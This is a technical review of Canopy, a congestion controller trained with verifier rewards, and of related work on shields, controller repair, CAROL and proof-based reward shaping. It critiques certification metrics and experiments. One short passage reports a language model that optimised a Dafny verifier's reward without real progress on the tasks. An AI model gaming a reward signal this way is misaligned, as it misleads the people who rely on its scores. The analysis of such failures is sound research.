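A differentiable loss term can have a fixed or an adjustable weight. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that raises the weight when the provable loss of reward under noise exceeds an allowed amount. They state a theorem that training converges to a verifiable controller, because the procedure is a standard way to solve constrained problems. That argument is optimistic for neural networks, since this kind of procedure can oscillate when the trade-off is not convex, so the trained controller still needs to be verified separately.

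### Enforcing the property while the controller runs

Unlike these training methods, a shield makes violations impossible if its assumptions hold, because it overrides unacceptable actions as the controller runs. In an example from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a train controller learns to optimise speed, energy use and comfort, while a monitor overrides its acceleration whenever too little track remains ahead.

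Canopy's performance property would be easy to enforce this way. After the network chooses a window, a short rule could cap it at the previous window under sustained high delay and raise it to at least the previous window under sustained low delay. The property would then hold on every input, without a verifier. This considerably weakens the case for training on the performance property alone, although a controller trained to comply may perform better than one that a rule keeps correcting. The robustness property is harder to enforce because the controller has no access to the noise-free measurement needed for comparison.

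A designer can also repair the network after training. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) observes that existing repair methods for complete control loops generally rely on fine-tuning, so they don't guarantee that the repair will finish or even make progress. Repair with explicit constraints on the network's outputs avoids this weakness, because the repaired network must satisfy the constraints wherever verification found a fault.

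### Old scores in the replay buffer

Canopy's reward route has another difficulty, which follows from the design of its learning algorithm, TD3. This is an inference, not an experimental finding.

TD3 stores the state, action, reward and next state from each past step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. An old raw reward remains valid because it measures how the network path responded to the action, but a verifier reward depends on the controller's weights when it was computed. Suppose a stored verifier reward is 0.81, and later updates loosen the bounds so that the same check would now give 0.6. TD3 keeps training with 0.81 unless the program recomputes the score.

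The buffer can hold two records with the same state and action but different verifier rewards. The usual convergence arguments in reinforcement learning don't cover Canopy's total reward, because they require the state and action to determine the reward, apart from random variation whose distribution stays fixed during training.

TD3 can still learn a correlation between actions and verifier rewards. A network that enlarges the window when delay is low probably also has a high output range for the low-delay case, so such actions tend to come with high verifier rewards. Learning from this correlation should work best when the real delay lies in the range under test. When the queue is empty, the chosen action gives little information about how the network would respond to a full queue, yet that response accounts for half of the verifier reward for the performance property.

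Recomputing the score for each sampled record would keep it current, but with five components this would add ten checks per record. A loss differentiated through the bounds always uses the current weights, so it does not go out of date.

### Useless ways to satisfy a property

Even a perfect solution to the constrained problem can behave badly if the property doesn't capture the intended behavior. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) defines two general kinds of property. A controller is robust if changing each input by at most ε changes the output by at most d. It is monotonic if raising one input, such as packet loss, doesn't move the output in the wrong direction by more than d. A controller with a constant output satisfies both for any d. It would pass a test that more loss must not enlarge the window, even though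 it ignores loss.

Canopy's performance property has a similar gap, because a window that never changes satisfies both of its cases.

If the verifier reward's weight, λ, is too large, a useless controller can score higher than a competent one. On the example link (48 Mbps, 20 ms), a window fixed at 10 packets earns a raw reward of 0.125 and a verifier reward of 1, while a competent controller earns 0.9 and 0.6. With λ = 0.25, the fixed window totals 0.34 and the competent controller 0.83. With λ = 0.75, the totals are 0.78 and 0.68, so the fixed window scores higher. The totals are equal at a λ of about 0.66.

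The variety of training links also helps, because no fixed window suits them all. A window fixed at 80 packets would get the maximum score on the example link, but bandwidth-delay products in Canopy's training set can range from about 2 to 6,400 packets.

It is harder to exclude a less extreme case, in which Orca's neural network always outputs 0 and the controller is simply Cubic. Its robustness score is then a perfect 1, and its raw reward may be respectable on many links. With λ = 0.25, an adaptive controller with a robustness score of 0.7 earns a higher combined reward than plain Cubic only if its raw reward is more than 0.1 higher. The verifier reward for robustness therefore favours ignoring delay wherever adapting to it brings only a modest gain.

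*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a related problem in another field. A language model was trained to write programs with proofs, using rewards from the verifier for the programming language Dafny. By the final checkpoint, the reward had reached 0.752 on training tasks but had fallen to 0.539 on validation tasks. The paper warns that the reward curve measures how well the model optimises for the verification pipeline, which may not mean progress on the original tasks.

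### Rewards from verified models of motion

Formal methods can also supply a reward without analysing the neural network. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch) starts with a hybrid-system model, which combines a controller's discrete decisions with equations for continuous motion. The model describes a vehicle approaching a lower speed limit, and a theorem prover establishes that a vehicle following the model's rules stays safe. A tool called ModelPlex then converts the model into a monitor, a formula for checking actual measurements against those rules.

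One rule requires full braking when the distance to the new limit is at most

(v² − d²) / 2B + (A/B + 1) × (Aε²/2 + vε)

Here v is the current speed, d the new limit, A the maximum acceleration, B the braking strength and ε the time between decisions. In Qian and Mitsch's simulation, A and B are 3 m/s² and ε is 0.1 seconds. A car travelling at 80 km/h towards a 40 km/h zone must therefore start braking about 66 metres before it. The monitor can penalise a late decision immediately, before the car breaks the limit.

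Qian and Mitsch turn the monitor into a reward by replacing each inequality with its margin, such as the limit minus the speed. They take the smallest margin when all of several conditions must hold, and the largest when any one is enough. They add the result to the ordinary reward only when it is negative. Rewarding positive margins could make the controller overcautious, since it would get more reward by staying far from the limit. Canopy's score avoids this problem by stopping at 1. The margins also mix units such as metres and metres per second, so the designer has to rescale them, and the choice of scale affects which violations matter most.

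Qian and Mitsch also test potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a safety score and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the additions over a run cancel except for the first and last terms. The controller can't accumulate extra reward by choosing one route over another, so shaping doesn't change which controller is optimal. Shaping can speed up learning, but if the optimal controller is unsafe without it, that controller remains both optimal and unsafe. Canopy's verifier reward, by contrast, accumulates at every step and is meant to change the optimum.

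In the driving simulation, training with monitor penalties converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward. Some controllers trained with the penalties still broke the speed limit when the next zone had a lower limit, and Qian and Mitsch suggest stronger penalties or a shield. The proof applies to vehicles that obey the model, and a penalty only encourages a learned controller to obey it.

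The monitor also checks only the action taken in the state reached, so it doesn't cover inputs that never come up in training. Canopy's verifier covers more inputs, but its property concerns a single decision, while the monitor is backed by a proof about the vehicle's subsequent motion. The monitor's penalty depends only on the state and the action, so it doesn't go out of date in a replay buffer.

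Other formal rewards use temporal logic, a language for requirements on sequences of events, such as "delay must fall within one second of exceeding its limit". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that scores how strongly a sequence of measurements satisfies or violates a formula. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another approach, which translates the formula into an automaton that tracks progress through the task, then bases a potential on the automaton's state.

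Most of these requirements can include progress as well as safety, which matters because a car can obey a speed limit by staying parked. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning* proposes also deriving the progress reward from a proof. A liveness proof shows that a system eventually reaches its goal, often using a quantity that measures progress towards it. The controller would earn a reward for making progress faster than the proof requires.

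## How far the properties were proved in congestion control experiments

Canopy's objective does not require a minimum verifier score, so the finished controller has to be measured to find out how much of a property it satisfies. Yang and colleagues measured this for two controllers, one trained on the performance property and one on the robustness property, but did not test a controller trained on both. The figures below come from the December 2024 version of their paper and may differ in the revised version.

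### Training and test conditions

Training used 256 emulated links, five components and a verifier weight λ of 0.25. Each link had its own copy of the controller, called an actor, and a central learner updated the neural network from the actors' experience.

Yang and colleagues give the buffer size as 2 BDP, which is 6 KB for the smallest combination of capacity and round-trip time and 19.2 MB for the largest. Their table of link settings lists 3 KB to 96 MB, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two ranges.

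The experiments compared Canopy with Orca. Orca was trained in rounds of 50,000 epochs, and the version that performed best was kept. Each controller ran five times on each of 22 traces. Four were recordings from commercial mobile networks, and the other 18 were synthetic. In the synthetic traces, bandwidth jumps at regular intervals, climbs gradually and then collapses, or climbs and falls gradually. Buffers held 1 or 5 times the bandwidth-delay product in the tests of the performance property, and 2 times in the tests of robustness.

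None of the traces resembles the training links, whose capacity never changed, so this is a reasonable test of unfamiliar conditions. But the synthetic set includes the traces that Yang and colleagues used to demonstrate Orca's failures, so it probably makes Orca look worse than a set chosen without Orca in mind would.

### Certified components and fully certified steps

At every decision in a test run, the verifier tried to certify each of 50 components. Yang and colleagues report two measures:

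- Certified components: the fraction of the 50 components that pass, averaged over all steps of the run.
- Fully certified steps: the fraction of steps at which all 50 components pass.

The second measure is stricter because it counts a step only if every component passes, which is required to prove the property for the whole range of delays. A controller that fails one component at every step scores 0.98 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The two measures agree, at 0.5, for a controller that passes every component at half the steps and none at the others.

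Splitting each of the five training components into ten can only raise these scores. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the combined output ranges for two halves of an input range always fit inside the range computed for the whole. The test scores are therefore closer to the true values than scores with five components would be.

### The scores

| | Canopy | Orca |
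|---|---|---|
| High delay, certified components | 0.54–0.69 | 0.24–0.44 |
| High delay, fully certified steps | 0.50–0.66 | within 0.14–0.30 |
| Low delay, certified components | 0.67–0.75 | 0.14–0.43 |
| Low delay, fully certified steps | 0.62–0.71 | within 0.10–0.39 |
| Robustness, fully certified steps | 0.44–0.70 | under 0.05 |

The ranges cover averages for different groups of traces and buffer sizes. Yang and colleagues report Orca's share of fully certified steps on the performance property only as ratios. Canopy's share was 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's under high delay and 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's under low delay. The table shows the widest limits those ratios allow. The 6.5-fold difference occurred on the mobile-network traces with large buffers. For robustness, Canopy's certified components reached 0.81 on the recorded traces and 0.68 on the synthetic ones.

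Canopy did much better than Orca on every measure, but it was still far from provably satisfying its property. The performance property requires both the high-delay and the low-delay case, which Yang and colleagues report separately. If one case is certified at 50% of steps and the other at 62%, both must be certified together at 12% of steps or more, and the overlap can't be larger than the smaller share. The verifier proved the complete performance property at somewhere between 12% and 66% of steps.

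Canopy's two measures are also close. Under high delay, 0.54 of components passed at the low end, and fully certified steps contribute 0.50 of that 0.54. If both figures come from the same traces, only about 8% of components passed at the remaining steps. The same calculation gives 9% at the high end, and 13% to 14% for low delay. At a given step, the proof seems to have either succeeded for the whole delay range or failed for nearly all of it.

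That pattern suggests that success depended mostly on what the 50 components of a step share, such as Cubic's proposed window and the measurements other than delay. A score of 0.6 is closer to full protection at a bit under 60% of moments, with very little at the rest, than to protection against 60% of possible delays at any moment.

The robustness results look different, with around 40% of components passing at the steps without a full certificate, if the low figures belong together and the high figures do too. This makes sense because components close to zero noise are easy to certify, as the congestion window barely moves there. The failures come from larger errors.

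### A missing baseline

Yang and colleagues left Cubic, Vegas and BBR out of this comparison because they said certified performance matters only for learned controllers. Cubic would still have been an informative baseline, because it ignores the delay readings and therefore has a perfect robustness score.

A controller that ignores delay would also do fairly well on the performance property. It always satisfies at least one of the two cases: the low-delay case if its window has grown, the high-delay case if it has shrunk, and both if it hasn't changed. Its scores for the two cases therefore add up to at least 1, out of a possible 2. Canopy's scores for fully certified steps add up to between 1.12 and 1.37, which is not far above that minimum.

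Orca's certified components add up to at most 0.87, so by this measure it does worse than a controller that ignores delay. Either Orca often responds to delay in the wrong direction, or the verifier's bounds on its output are too loose to show that it responds correctly.

### What an uncertified component means

A component can fail certification because it contains a real violation or because its bound is too loose, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Yang and colleagues therefore overreach when they treat a low share of fully certified steps as a sign of bad worst-case performance.

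How much looseness matters depends heavily on how a network was trained. Mao and colleagues measure tightness, the true width of a network's output range divided by the width that interval bound propagation computes. They trained a small image classifier in several ways. When they used adversarial examples but no interval bounds, tightness was between 0.001 and 0.007, so the computed range was at least 140 times as wide as the true one. Training directly with interval bounds raised tightness to between 0.80 and 0.98.

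Orca's network is smaller than that classifier, so its bounds are probably not as loose. For a freshly initialised network with hidden layers of 256 neurons and no activation functions, Mao and colleagues' formula gives an average computed range about 13 times as wide as the true one, or more. Splitting the input into components reduces the excess, and training can change the ratio. Still, loose bounds probably explain some of Orca's low score, and some of Canopy's advantage probably comes from being easier to verify. That ease of verification may matter less for Canopy than for the classifiers, because Canopy's training doesn't adjust the weights directly to tighten the bounds.

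Testing with the training verifier adds to this problem. Gowal and colleagues note that several earlier studies found that training against one verification method makes a network easy to verify with that method only. They therefore scored their classifiers with an exact solver, falling back on an approximation after ten minutes per image. For networks trained with interval bounds, the solver and interval bounds mostly agreed. On handwritten digits, the verified error rate was 8.05% with the solver and 8.21% with interval bounds alone. On one harder task, it was 49.98% with the solver and 55.88% with interval bounds. The gap could be much larger for a network trained without interval bounds, such as Orca.

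An exact check looks feasible here, since Orca's network has 512 hidden neurons and the smallest classifier that Gowal and colleagues checked had about 8,300. Running the network on random delays from each uncertified component would take less computation. Any delay that produced an unacceptable window would be a real violation, though finding none wouldn't prove that the property holds. Yang and colleagues report neither check. However, Canopy also did better in their measurements of throughput and delay when the delay readings were noisy. Those measurements don't depend on bounds, so loose bounds can't explain the whole difference.

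A component that passes is much stronger evidence, except for the possibility of rounding error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that interval bounds can miss the actual output if the verifier doesn't account for the order in which the deployed network adds its numbers. For a congestion window, this should matter only when a bound falls almost exactly on the limit.

### How the two rewards changed during training

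Yang and colleagues also tracked both rewards during training. Orca's raw reward rose, but its verifier reward fell. Orca never receives the verifier reward, so nothing in its training prevented this. Canopy finished with a better verifier reward than Orca, with little loss of raw reward.

Together, the curves suggest that the two objectives conflict only mildly at λ = 0.25. If high raw reward required breaking the property, Canopy would have lost much more raw reward. Many controllers probably earn similar raw reward but differ in how much of the property they satisfy, and ordinary training does not favor the ones that satisfy more.

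The fall in Orca's verifier reward may also be partly due to where training starts. An untrained network whose outputs stay near zero leaves Cubic's window almost unchanged. Like any controller that ignores delay, it satisfies about one of the two cases at each step, which gives a verifier reward of around 0.5. As the network learns to react to its measurements, its output ranges widen, and some cross the limit even if the reactions are sensible. The curve alone can't show how much of the decline was due to worse behaviour.

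This also affects the comparison between the finished controllers. Yang and colleagues selected the best-performing version of Orca, and an earlier version might have had higher certification scores but a lower raw reward.

Researchers who train image classifiers with guarantees have the same difficulty. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that reporting a single setting can mislead, because ordinary and certified accuracy conflict and each setting is only one compromise between them. They instead searched for all the best compromises each training method can reach. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published results on both kinds of accuracy, and recent progress looked smaller than researchers had assumed.

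Canopy's certification scores likewise come from one setting, λ = 0.25 with five components. Yang and colleagues also trained controllers with λ = 0.5 and 0.75, but they describe the effect on throughput and delay, not on certification. Scores for those controllers would show how many more steps could be certified with a larger verifier weight, and whether the share of certified steps levels off well below 1.

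### The cost of verification during training

The epoch rates that Yang and colleagues measured imply the following training times.

| | Epochs per second | Time per epoch | Time for 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 29.6 | 34 ms | 28 minutes |
| Canopy, 1 component | 17.7 | 56 ms | 47 minutes |
| Canopy, 5 components | 6.2 | 161 ms | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Canopy, 10 components | 3.4 | 294 ms | 4 hours 5 minutes |

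With five components, training takes almost five times as long as Orca's. Interval bounds increased the training time of Gowal and colleagues' smallest digit classifier from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds per epoch, a factor of 2.3.

Much of Canopy's extra time is probably avoidable. Each check adds 11 to 13 ms, but the arithmetic should take well under a millisecond, because the network's largest layer has only about 65,000 weights. The rest is presumably software overhead. The time also grows almost in proportion to the number of checks, which suggests that the program runs them one after another. The checks are independent, so the program could pass all the components through the network as one batch, and finer slices would then add much less time.

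The trained controller runs without the verifier, so it can be as fast as Orca. Certifying a decision on a live connection, with 50 components and two cases, would add about 1.3 seconds at the verifier speed measured in training. That is more than three times the longest minimum round-trip time among the training links.

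## Throughput and delay after training with a verifier

A higher certification score matters to users only if their connections also improve, so Yang and colleagues measured average delay, p95 delay and utilisation (the share of available capacity that a controller uses) on the same 22 traces. They averaged each measure separately for the synthetic traces and the mobile network recordings. The table compares the controller trained on the performance property (λ = 0.25, five components) with Orca.

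| Canopy compared with Orca | 1 BDP buffer | 5 BDP buffer |
|---|---|---|
| p95 delay | 7–38% lower | 29–78% lower |
| Average delay | 31–38% lower | – |
| Utilisation | 0.1% and 5% higher | 7.5% lower on highly variable links |
| Packet losses | 18% fewer (synthetic), 30% fewer (recorded) | – |

With shallow buffers, average delay fell by at least 31% in both groups of traces, but p95 delay apparently fell by only 7% in one of them. This is odd for a method aimed at worst cases, and probably happens because a shallow buffer limits how bad delay can get. When capacity suddenly drops, almost any controller fills the buffer for a while. If the buffer is full for more than 5% of the run, p95 is the delay of a full buffer. A 5 BDP buffer leaves much more room for tail delay to differ between controllers.

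The p95 delay also fails to reveal when a controller sends too little, because sending too little keeps delay low. Both of Orca's failures on the hand-built traces were of this kind. Such a collapse lowers average utilisation, but good performance during the rest of the run can hide it. Tail throughput, such as the rate a controller exceeds in 95% of seconds, would have tested more directly whether the verifier reward fixed the problem.

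### Why the buffer size matters

With a 1 BDP buffer, the example link (48 Mbps, 20 ms) can queue 80 packets and drops packets once the window exceeds 160. If 1 on the delay scale means a full buffer, the high-delay case begins at a window of 140. A controller that satisfies the property stops increasing its window there, 20 packets before the buffer fills.

Avoiding a loss can also protect throughput, because Cubic cuts its window by 30% after each one. After a cut from 160 to 112 packets, the window still fills the link at 48 Mbps. But if the capacity then doubles to 96 Mbps, that window uses only 70% of it, while a window of 140 packets would use 88%. A more cautious controller can therefore have both lower delay and higher utilisation.

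Yang and colleagues point out that Orca trained only with 2 BDP buffers and so never learned to handle smaller ones. Canopy trained on the same links, so its advantage with shallow buffers comes from the verifier reward, unless one training run was luckier than the other. This advantage is probably the best evidence in their paper that the reward helps under unfamiliar conditions.

With deep buffers, Canopy had lower delay but also somewhat lower throughput. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower throughput to Canopy being slow to use new capacity, because the low-delay case applies only once the queue has drained below the threshold. Even then, the property only forbids shrinking the window, so any growth has to come from Cubic or from what the network learned through the raw reward.

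A long queue is useful when capacity suddenly rises. Suppose the example link slows to 12 Mbps for a few seconds and then returns to 48 Mbps. A window of 200 packets causes 180 ms of queueing delay during the slow period but fills the restored link immediately. With a window of 60 packets, the delay is only 40 ms, but the sender uses just 75% of the restored link until the window grows. On links that change this often, keeping queues short normally means losing some utilisation.

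The size of the delay reduction is harder to explain. If 1 on the delay scale means a full buffer, the property permits up to three quarters of the queueing delay of a permanently full buffer, yet Canopy's p95 delay was up to 78% lower than Orca's. Either the scale has a different reference point, or the network learned to avoid delay much more strongly than the property requires. The second explanation is plausible because the score D can reward deeper cuts than the property requires.

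### Results against Cubic, Vegas and BBR

Canopy's p95 delay was 13–47% lower than Cubic's with shallow buffers and 57–84% lower with deep ones. Its utilisation was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of Vegas. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that Canopy provides the best of both is generous, because they compare it with Cubic on delay and with Vegas on utilisation, where each is weak. A controller that was merely a compromise between the two would also have lower delay than Cubic and higher utilisation than Vegas.

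The comparison with BBR is more informative, because BBR is also designed to keep queues short without leaving capacity unused. Canopy had 12–37% lower delay than BBR but used only 92–98% as much capacity. These figures exclude synthetic traces with deep buffers, one of the four combinations of trace group and buffer size. Someone on a video call might prefer Canopy for its lower delay, but someone downloading a large file would prefer BBR.

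### Noisy delay readings

Yang and colleagues separately tested the controller trained on the robustness property, using 2 BDP buffers. They ran it and Orca with and without random errors of up to 5% in the queueing delay readings. With the errors, Orca's utilisation fell by up to 18%, while the robustness-trained controller's fell by at most 2% and still averaged 95%.

Orca sometimes did better with noise than without it. Yang and colleagues suggest that on traces where Orca was already making poor decisions, a random error occasionally led it to make a better one. They therefore treat any large change in either direction as a sign of unreliability.

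The difference between 18% and 2% is large, but a controller can also produce the same result by ignoring delay, as Cubic does. An average utilisation of 95% doesn't rule this out, because Cubic can also keep a link busy by filling the buffer. Comparing the robustness-trained controller's delay with Orca's when there is no noise would help settle the question, but that comparison is missing. The robustness-trained controller's imperfect certification scores suggest that it still reacts somewhat to delay.

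The test used the same size of error as the training property, so it doesn't show how the controller handles errors of 10%. It also lacks an obvious baseline, Orca trained with random noise added to its delay readings. Adding noise would take less compute than running a verifier and would expose the learner to the same kind of error.

### Changing the verifier weight and the number of components

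Yang and colleagues also varied λ and N for the controller trained on the performance property. The table gives their results relative to the main setting.

| Setting | Delay | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25, N = 5 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 0.5, N = 5 | 0.68 | 0.918 |
| λ = 0.75, N = 5 | 0.58 | 0.899 |
| λ = 0.25, N = 1 | 1.88 (p95) | – |
| λ = 0.25, N = 10 | 0.73 | lower |

Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the value of a point of verifier reward relative to a point of raw reward, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 triples it again. The first increase cut delay by 32% and utilisation by 8.2%, and the second cut them by a further 15% and 2%. Most of the change therefore came from the first increase, and the controller remained usable even after the ninefold increase in relative value. The fixed window of 10 packets, which would score best at λ = 0.75 on the example link alone, evidently did not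 score best on the varied training links.

Yang and colleagues say that with a larger weight, the learner cannot optimise the raw reward. Their figures don't clearly support this. Orca's raw reward divides throughput by delay, so losing 8.2% of throughput while cutting the average round-trip time by 32% would raise it by about a third. The raw reward could still have fallen if the 32% refers only to queueing delay or tail delay, or if delay was already so low that reducing it further didn't change the reward. But if the raw reward rose, choosing λ = 0.25 as the best setting gives throughput more importance than the raw reward does.

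Yang and colleagues attribute the results for N to the tighter bounds, which give the learner more accurate feedback. With one component, the bounds were too loose to control delay. Delay was 27% lower with ten components than with five, but utilisation also fell.

However, tighter bounds also increase the verifier reward's influence on the learner at the same λ. Suppose the possible changes in the window span 10 packets, and half of that range is acceptable. Moving the range down by 5 packets makes all of it acceptable, which raises the score from 0.5 to 1 if the bounds are exact. If the computed range is seven times too wide, the same improvement raises the score by only about 0.07.

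This would make increasing N similar to increasing λ, and the measurements seem consistent with that. Doubling N from 5 to 10 changed delay by nearly as much as doubling λ from 0.25 to 0.5, and both lowered utilisation. Testing whether precision has a separate benefit would require varying λ for each N and comparing controllers with equal utilisation. If N = 1 with a larger λ reached the same delay as N = 5, the extra components would require more computation to achieve the same effect as increasing λ.

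The stronger influence of the verifier reward seems to explain the fall in utilisation better than the tightening of interval bounds, which lowers accuracy in image classifiers. Mao and colleagues found that how much training tightens these bounds depends mainly on the size of the input region passed through the network, and less on the size of the errors the network must withstand. A larger N splits the input into smaller regions, so by this account ten components should have reduced performance less than five, but utilisation was lower with ten. The comparison is loose because Canopy learns from the bounds only through a reward.

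All these differences warrant some caution because Yang and colleagues do not describe repeating any training with the same settings, and two runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce noticeably different controllers. They also do not mention a separate set of traces for choosing λ and N, so the main results may slightly favour the chosen setting. The near doubling of p95 delay at N = 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between N = 5 and N = 10 is less certain.

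### Better worst cases or a preference for low delay

The verifier reward is meant to improve Canopy's performance by correcting bad decisions at delays that training seldom reaches. But the gains could also come from the content of the property. "Don't grow the window when delay is high" is a hand-written rule, which Yang and colleagues compare to Vegas. Rewarding Orca for following such a rule would probably lower delay even without formal proofs.

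Designers can certainly move a learned controller towards lower delay without a verifier. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Congestion Control*, used the reward

reward = w₁ × throughput score + w₂ × latency score + w₃ × loss score

where the three weights add up to 1. Their controller, MOCC, receives the weights as an extra input, so a single neural network can serve applications with different needs. They set the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for high throughput and to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for low latency. For comparison, they trained one copy of the learned controller Aurora for throughput and another for latency, and the copies ended up at different points on the trade-off. In one test, the latency-trained copy used only 66% of the link, while MOCC set for throughput used 89%. In another, the throughput-trained copy's latency ratio was 1.48, against 1.16 for MOCC set for low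 latency.

Several of Canopy's results appear to show the same trade of utilisation for lower delay. Delay and utilisation both fall as λ rises. Both are also lower than BBR's, and lower than Orca's on variable links with deep buffers. On these results alone, one could describe Canopy as a version of Orca tuned more strongly to avoid queues.

The shallow-buffer results don't fit that description as well, because Canopy reduced delay without losing utilisation. Orca must have been making plain mistakes there. The verifier reward helped remove them, but a sensible rule of thumb could have done so without bounds on the network's output. The noise results are the hardest to explain as a preference for low delay, because the robustness property doesn't specify whether delay should be high or low.

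An experimenter could test the simplest version of the alternative by retraining Orca with several delay penalties and plotting p95 delay against utilisation for each. If Canopy had lower delay than every version of Orca with the same utilisation, its gains would be more than a move along the usual trade-off between delay and utilisation.

That comparison still wouldn't separate the verifier's effect from the rule's. A better experiment would keep the property, λ and the training links, and remove only the bounds. At each step, the training program would run the network on, say, five randomly chosen delay histories for each case and reward it for the share of acceptable windows. If this controller performed as well as Canopy, the rule would explain the measured gains, and the verifier would be useful mainly for certification. This seems quite possible. The network is small and only the delay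 readings vary, so a few random samples would probably reveal most large violations. If Canopy did better, especially on the worst traces, that would be good evidence for training with bounds.

It would also be worth testing Orca with its weights unchanged and a short rule enforcing the property at runtime. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, similarly add rules to other controllers to correct risky decisions without retraining. They also object that Canopy relies on constraints specific to congestion control, which don't carry over to other networking tasks. If a rule gave Orca most of Canopy's lower delay, the gains would come from the designers' knowledge of congestion, so they wouldn't carry over either.

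Yang and colleagues report none of these three comparisons. Their results show that training with this property and this verifier improved on Orca in several respects, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

### One sender on an emulated link

The December 2024 paper tests one sender at a time on emulated links and has no results for competing flows, fairness or real Internet paths. These are serious omissions because a congestion controller's main purpose is to let many senders share a network. The revised paper may include some of these results.

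Orca already has trouble sharing bandwidth. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) tested pairs of flows over an emulated 100 Mbps link, starting the second flow a quarter of the way through the first. When both flows used Orca with the same minimum round-trip time and a 1 BDP buffer, one consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. Cubic shared the link much more evenly. With a 4 BDP buffer, an Orca flow that joined after a Cubic flow got no bandwidth. The paper attributes this to Orca's reliance on the lowest delay and highest throughput it has observed, which it can't measure properly when another sender has already filled the buffer.

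Canopy's performance property could make this worse, because its high-delay case applies whichever flow caused the delay. Suppose a Cubic flow is using nearly all of the example link, with a 5 BDP buffer that holds 400 packets. Cubic's window climbs to 480 packets and a loss cuts it to 336, so the queue varies between 256 and 400 packets, or 64% and 100% of the buffer. By Cubic's growth formula, the queue fills more than 75% of the buffer for almost nine tenths of each cycle. A Canopy flow that satisfied the property could hardly ever grow its window, and the low-delay case would never prevent the window from shrinking. Such a flow could be fully certified and still get almost no throughput. It is unknown whether Canopy's actual controllers behave this way, since they satisfy the property only part of the time.

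The property could also do harm when the network path changes. Canopy's traces vary a link's capacity, but a new route or a moving satellite can also change the minimum round-trip time. In another experiment, Mazilu and colleagues changed both every ten seconds, choosing capacities between 1 and 100 Mbps and minimum round-trip times between 20 and 200 ms. Orca performed badly, and in one run its sending rate collapsed after the round-trip time jumped. Cubic performed best of the controllers they tested.

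If the minimum round-trip time on the example link rose from 20 to 200 ms, a window of 80 packets would use only 10% of the capacity. But a sender that still assumed a 20 ms minimum would treat the extra 180 ms as queueing delay. If that counted as high delay, the property would forbid the sender from increasing its window, even though the queue was empty.

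## Proofs over whole runs and the network model they need

Each of Canopy's certificates covers one decision, but throughput and delay depend on how thousands of decisions interact. The window the controller chooses affects the queue length a round trip later, the queue affects the next delay reading, and the controller uses that reading to choose its next window. To prove that delay always falls back below 30 ms within a second, for example, a verifier has to follow this loop many times. It therefore needs a model of how the network responds, as well as the controller's weights.

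Small errors can compound over successive decisions. Canopy's robustness property lets a measurement error change the window by 1%. If each window builds on the previous one and every error is in the same direction, the window could be about 2.7 times as large as it should be after 100 decisions (1.01^100). On a real path, the growing queue would normally make the controller cut its window long before that, but a proof about single decisions can't capture this feedback.

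The verifier's imprecision compounds too. Suppose the queue is within 10 packets of its target, and the controller removes half of the deviation at every step. The deviation is then at most 5 packets after one step and 2.5 after two. A verifier that uses boxes computes a range of −5 to 5 for the first correction and subtracts it from the range of −10 to 10 for the deviation. Because it doesn't record that a large deviation always comes with a large correction, it gets −15 to 15. After ten steps, its range extends to 577 packets either side of the target, while the true deviation is at most 0.01.

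### How CAROL bounds the reward of a run

CAROL, a 2023 method by two of Canopy's authors and a colleague, addresses this problem for simulated robots. Yang and colleagues consider an adversary that can change the controller's observations by up to ε at every step but can't change the robot's state. The property is that no such adversary can lower the expected reward of a run by more than a chosen amount Δ. Since the property uses the task's own reward, nobody has to write a rule about which actions are good.

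The learner has no equations for the robot's motion, so CAROL trains a second neural network to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. It then follows ranges through both networks:

1. Widen the range of actual states by ε to get the possible observations.
2. Pass the observations through the controller, using interval bound propagation, to get the possible actions.
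3. Pass the actual states and the actions through the learned model, and widen the result by a margin for model error, to get the possible next states and rewards.
4. Add the rewards to the running total and repeat.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step example. The state starts at 1, and the controller's action equals its observation. The reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that same sum plus random noise that averages zero. The adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5.

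| | No adversary | Any allowed adversary |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 | 1 |
| Observation and action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Second state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Observation and action | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Total reward | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The expected reward is 6 and the guaranteed reward is 4. Two adversaries in the example reduce the total only to 5.9 and 5.1, so someone who tested only those two would overestimate the worst-case reward. The bound of 4 is exact, because an adversary that subtracts 0.5 both times reduces the total to 4.

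The guaranteed loss is 0.5 in the first step and 1.5 in the second. In a third step it would be 3.5, because the earlier errors have moved the state. The bounds widen here because the system itself amplifies errors, so a tighter verifier wouldn't narrow them.

CAROL penalises the gap between expected and guaranteed reward, which is 2 in the example:

loss = ordinary loss + μ × (gap − Δ)

The multiplier μ is an adjustable penalty weight of the kind described earlier. Differentiating the gap through both the controller and the model roughly doubles the time each training step takes.

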